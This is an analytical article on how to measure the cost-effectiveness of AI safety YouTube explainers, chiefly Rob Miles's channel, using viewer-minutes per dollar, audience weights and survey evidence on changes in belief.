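Qf, for fidelity, covers how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. Scores are relative to the average Miles video. If having someone watch one minute of that video is worth as much as having them watch four minutes of another, the other video scores 0.25. Miles scores 1 by definition, so his score is not evidence that he explains things well. The other channels scored about 0.5 or less.

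Qm, the score for alignment of message, runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the rater wants people to hear. A rater who most wants viewers to take up careers in AI safety might give 0.5 to a video that calls for a pause in AI development.

The last two weights overlap because both include how much the rater values the message. A rater who finds a message unimportant can therefore mark it down twice, and multiplying the weights compounds the penalty.

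The weights also vary widely with the rater. Abramovitch gave Trazzi, whose podcast was on the list, a combined weight of 0.2 for YouTube, while Trazzi calculated 2.7 for himself. On the original weights, a minute of Trazzi's channel was worth a sixtieth of a minute of Miles's, although Trazzi's second most watched video is an interview with Miles.

### Miles's minutes and money

The study attributed 31.6 million viewer-minutes to Miles and estimated his costs at $1 million, assuming he needed about $100,000 a year for ten years. That is 31.6 viewer-minutes per dollar before weighting. With his audience weight of 12 and full marks for fidelity and alignment, the result is about 379 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes (QAVM) per dollar.

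Even the unweighted figure compares well with cruder ways to buy attention. Abramovitch estimates that paying people the average global wage of about $6 an hour to watch videos would buy 10 viewer-minutes per dollar, and that paying YouTube to promote existing videos would buy about 8. Neither figure includes the cost of making the videos.

Miles replied that the study had missed most of his audience. YouTube had recorded 773,130 hours (46.4 million minutes) of viewing on his own channel. The study had also left out Computerphile. Using a modified version of the script, he estimated another 97.3 million minutes for his Computerphile videos about AI.

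He also doubted the cost. According to an AI research tool, his grants totaled only about $300,000, less than he had thought. He concluded, "I am not good at asking for money."

| Viewer-minutes counted | Cost counted | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (own channel, estimated) | $1 million | 32 |
| 143.7 million (own channel and Computerphile) | $300,000 | 479 |
| 121.2 million (the same, without his earliest videos) | $300,000 | 404 |
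| 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 |

The figure of 479 overstates Miles's cost-effectiveness because it leaves out his unpaid time, his Patreon income and Computerphile's production costs. It can't be compared with the figures for other creators, because Abramovitch counted their unpaid time as a cost. The figure of 144 is roughly comparable, although it still omits Computerphile's costs and relies on a guess of $100,000 a year.

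A grantmaker that wants to know what its own money bought has more reason to divide by the grants. It should then exclude the videos Miles made before his first grant, so 404 is the better number. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* grant report (2019) lists $39,000 for him, and the fund gave him another $60,000 in September 2020. But even 404 is based on all his later videos, including any he would have made without the grants.

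His correction also casts some doubt on the 33% figure. If the study's 31.6 million and YouTube's 46.4 million cover the same videos, people watched about 48% of each video on average. Trazzi thought 33% was too high for podcasts and reported about 12% for the most viewed episodes of The Inside View. Errors that large can easily change the order of a ranking.

About two thirds of Miles's viewing minutes come from Computerphile's audience. Other funders have bought access to an existing audience more directly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on ControlAI's own channel together drew just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTuber drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science show SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. A funder should find out what such a deal costs per minute watched before paying somebody to start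 a channel.

### More expensive videos

Abramovitch and Chen first estimated Rational Animations' funding from public grants. The channel then told them it had spent more than they thought, $4.4 million in all, which lowered its score. According to Abramovitch, that was more than all the other channels combined. Rational Animations ranked eighth with or without the quality weights.

The weights still matter in a comparison with Miles. Rational Animations scored 4 for its audience against his 12, and at most about half his score for fidelity. If their messages count equally, a minute of Miles's channel is worth at least six minutes of Rational Animations. That gap seems too large, given that Miles narrates many of Rational Animations' videos. Trazzi objected to the difference in audience weights alone, and another commenter, who shows Rational Animations to groups of friends, thought the study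 underrated it.

Expensive videos can still be good value. At the end of 2025, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, published figures for the first two long videos on its channel AI in Context. The first, about the scenario AI 2027, cost about $160,000 including staff time, and people watched it for 1.4 million hours, or about 525 viewer-minutes per dollar. The second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, cost slightly more and got about 144 viewer-minutes per dollar, the same as Miles's videos at full cost.

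Two videos by one team, with similar budgets, differed by a factor of more than three. The team thought the topic was probably a major reason for the first one's success, but it had also announced that video to 500,000 people in its newsletter. A funder should be wary of judging a new channel by its first hit. Miles's average covers many videos over many years, so it is a better guide to how his next one will do.

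80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently afterwards. It guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website. Because that range is so wide, knowing exactly what an hour of viewing costs does little to show whether the videos are worth the money.

### Who came to AI safety through Miles?

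Abramovitch based Miles's audience weight of 12 on conversations with about 50 people over three days, asking which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. All of them named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos. Abramovitch hadn't expected this from the view counts, and added the audience weight to the formula as a result.

Trazzi found several problems with this. Miles was the first AI safety YouTuber and for years almost the only person making solo videos on the subject, so people who entered the field then had few others to name. The sample was also local, since Abramovitch had met about 46 of the 50 people at Mox, a San Francisco venue, and at a social event called Taco Tuesday. The other four were acquaintances who worked in AI safety.

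Trazzi also suspected that the argument was circular. Abramovitch had asked people he considered valuable to reach, found that they watched Miles, and concluded that people who watch Miles are valuable to reach. But most of Miles's viewers could be quite unlike the people at Mox.

Abramovitch accepted that the sample leaned towards San Francisco and AI safety, but said that he hadn't gone looking for people in the field and that they had named other creators too, after Miles. He also argued, without relying on the sample, that many of Miles's viewers come from Computerphile and are young people who enjoy technical problems, and that trading firms pay a lot to advertise to that kind of audience.

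Trazzi and Shapira both had a stake in the result because the study ranked their work low. Shapira also wanted the ranking to allow for future growth. Their interest is a reason to check their figures, but it doesn't make the sampling problem any less real. Trazzi became less critical after hearing how Abramovitch had chosen the 50, and agreed that the answers made sense if the aim was to reach potential researchers in that group.

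The three careers are more interesting than the 50 first mentions because the Long-Term Future Fund hoped to pay for videos that lead people to do useful research, and being well known is only a means to that. But nobody asked the three people what they would have done without the videos. Someone who liked Computerphile enough to change careers might have found the subject a year later through a book or a friend.

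Broader evidence on how people enter the field is suggestive but limited. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* grant report, the fund manager Oliver Habryka wrote that it wouldn't surprise him if more than 15% of the people who discovered AI alignment in the past year had done so through Miles's channel. This was a guess, and he made it while explaining why he had just funded Miles again. He also saw at least a 5% chance that growth was bad for the field at that time, because newcomers might spread bad ideas or make it harder to coordinate. If he was right to worry, recruiting many people could count against the videos.

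A survey by AI Safety Support points the same way. In early 2021, the organisation asked people interested in AI safety what help they needed. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser estimated from when the answers arrived that half the respondents had come from Miles's audience. His viewers were evidently willing to fill in a form about working on AI safety. The estimate doesn't mean that half the field came from him, because a survey that reaches his followers will include a lot of them.

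The same organiser recalled that many respondents wanted help that already existed but hadn't heard of it, which supports giving viewers a next step such as AISafety.info. Another commenter offered to privately share a 70-person survey about what had convinced people of AI risk. Publishing an anonymised version would help funders more than further guesswork.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, used a better method in 2020. It surveyed people who were doing or considering work on the long-term future and asked, in several ways, what had been important in their path to it. Respondents could credit a friend, a book or a course as well as a video, while Abramovitch's question allowed only YouTubers. Anyone who repeats the survey for Miles should also ask whether respondents would have entered the field without him and, if so, how much later.

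### Watching, acting and learning

Trazzi's most basic objection was to watch time itself. Abramovitch had said that funders really want to buy thought, career changes, protests or letters to governments. Trazzi replied that a good list should then put the YouTube channel Siliconversations first. It made a video solely to get viewers to email their political representatives, and they sent more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40. Trazzi understood that Rational Animations' collaboration with ControlAI had produced far fewer emails from 1.4 million views.

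Trazzi proposed multiplying views by the share of viewers who follow the video's call to action. This works well for a video with a single call to action, but most of Miles's explainers don't have one. Trazzi admitted that the measure might be short-sighted, since a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years. Abramovitch similarly defended long videos, saying that people often spend one to three years with such material before a major change.

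The formula treats every minute alike, so a hundred people who watch for one minute each count the same as one person who watches for a hundred. Several readers thought that the first minute on a new subject matters much more than the hundredth, while Abramovitch thought that value falls only slightly as minutes add up. How minutes are weighted has a large effect on the results. When one reader used the study's original figures to rank the channels by views per dollar, Miles got 7 and Rational Animations 5, compared with 36 for AI in Context and 217 for Trazzi's short clips on TikTok.

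Views and minutes watched don't measure whether anyone understood the video. One commenter, who makes interactive training videos, pointed out that YouTube gives creators no data on learning, and suggested that the study had measured the cost of a view. One alternative is to put questions inside the video. In the commenter's own workshops, the share of people who considered AI as important as the evolution of humans rose from about 10% to 40%. But this measures a change of opinion, and a participant could change their answer without being able to explain any problem in AI safety.

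Some evidence of whether viewers act on the videos would be easy to get. Miles's video on careers links to 80,000 Hours' advising service, which could record how many people came from the video, how many applied, and what they were doing a year later.

### Experiments on belief

Surveys before and after a talk or a video come closer to measuring an effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event where Soares gave a 13-minute talk, discussed objections with Kestin for about 35 minutes and then took questions. Roughly 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that largely unimpeded AI development would cause human extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50% to 70%.

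The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could shift by 20 points if a few of them moved up one range. The average rose by about six points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% moved up and nobody moved down. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down.

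This fits the idea that explainers affect newcomers most. But there was no control group, people had chosen to attend a talk on Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered the second survey just after hearing him speak. Some may have felt they ought to give a higher number. Kestin and Soares acknowledged most of these limits. It is also unclear whether a higher estimate is more accurate, since AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

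The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about existential risks, has tested news items and some YouTube videos in a similar way. People rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after an item. A Fox News video raised the average by 0.7 points, and a CNBC item raised it by 1.3. The group's founder says that 22% of people, on average, changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and kept the new view. These results are encouraging for video, but the participants were paid survey-takers who had to be attentive, while YouTube viewers can click away.

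Specialists may be harder to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate courses or professional experience in machine learning. Reading articles about AI safety shifted their opinions too little to establish an effect. Concern also may not lead to action. *From catastrophic to concrete* (2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms such as lost jobs.

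All these studies measure what people believe or how worried they are, but Miles mainly wants his explainers to help people understand ideas. Someone could finish his mesa-optimizer video no more worried than before and still have learned what he wanted to teach.

One project set out to measure understanding. A Berkeley undergraduate asked for $14,800 on the funding site Manifund to test the QAVM formula on viewers. The student planned to hold eight watch parties of ten people each and record what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three paid raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos, and four experts would check the scoring rules. The student had moved into governance research by January 2026, according to their Manifund profile, which shows $6,060 in donations but no results.

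A smaller experiment could answer the main question by randomly assigning a hundred people to watch either Miles's video on inner alignment or a Computerphile video on something else. A week later, the researchers would describe a new AI system that has learned the wrong goal, and ask each person what went wrong and whether a better reward would have prevented it. Someone who doesn't know which video each person saw would mark the answers. Paying everyone for an hour at the $40 rate the Berkeley student planned would cost $4,000.
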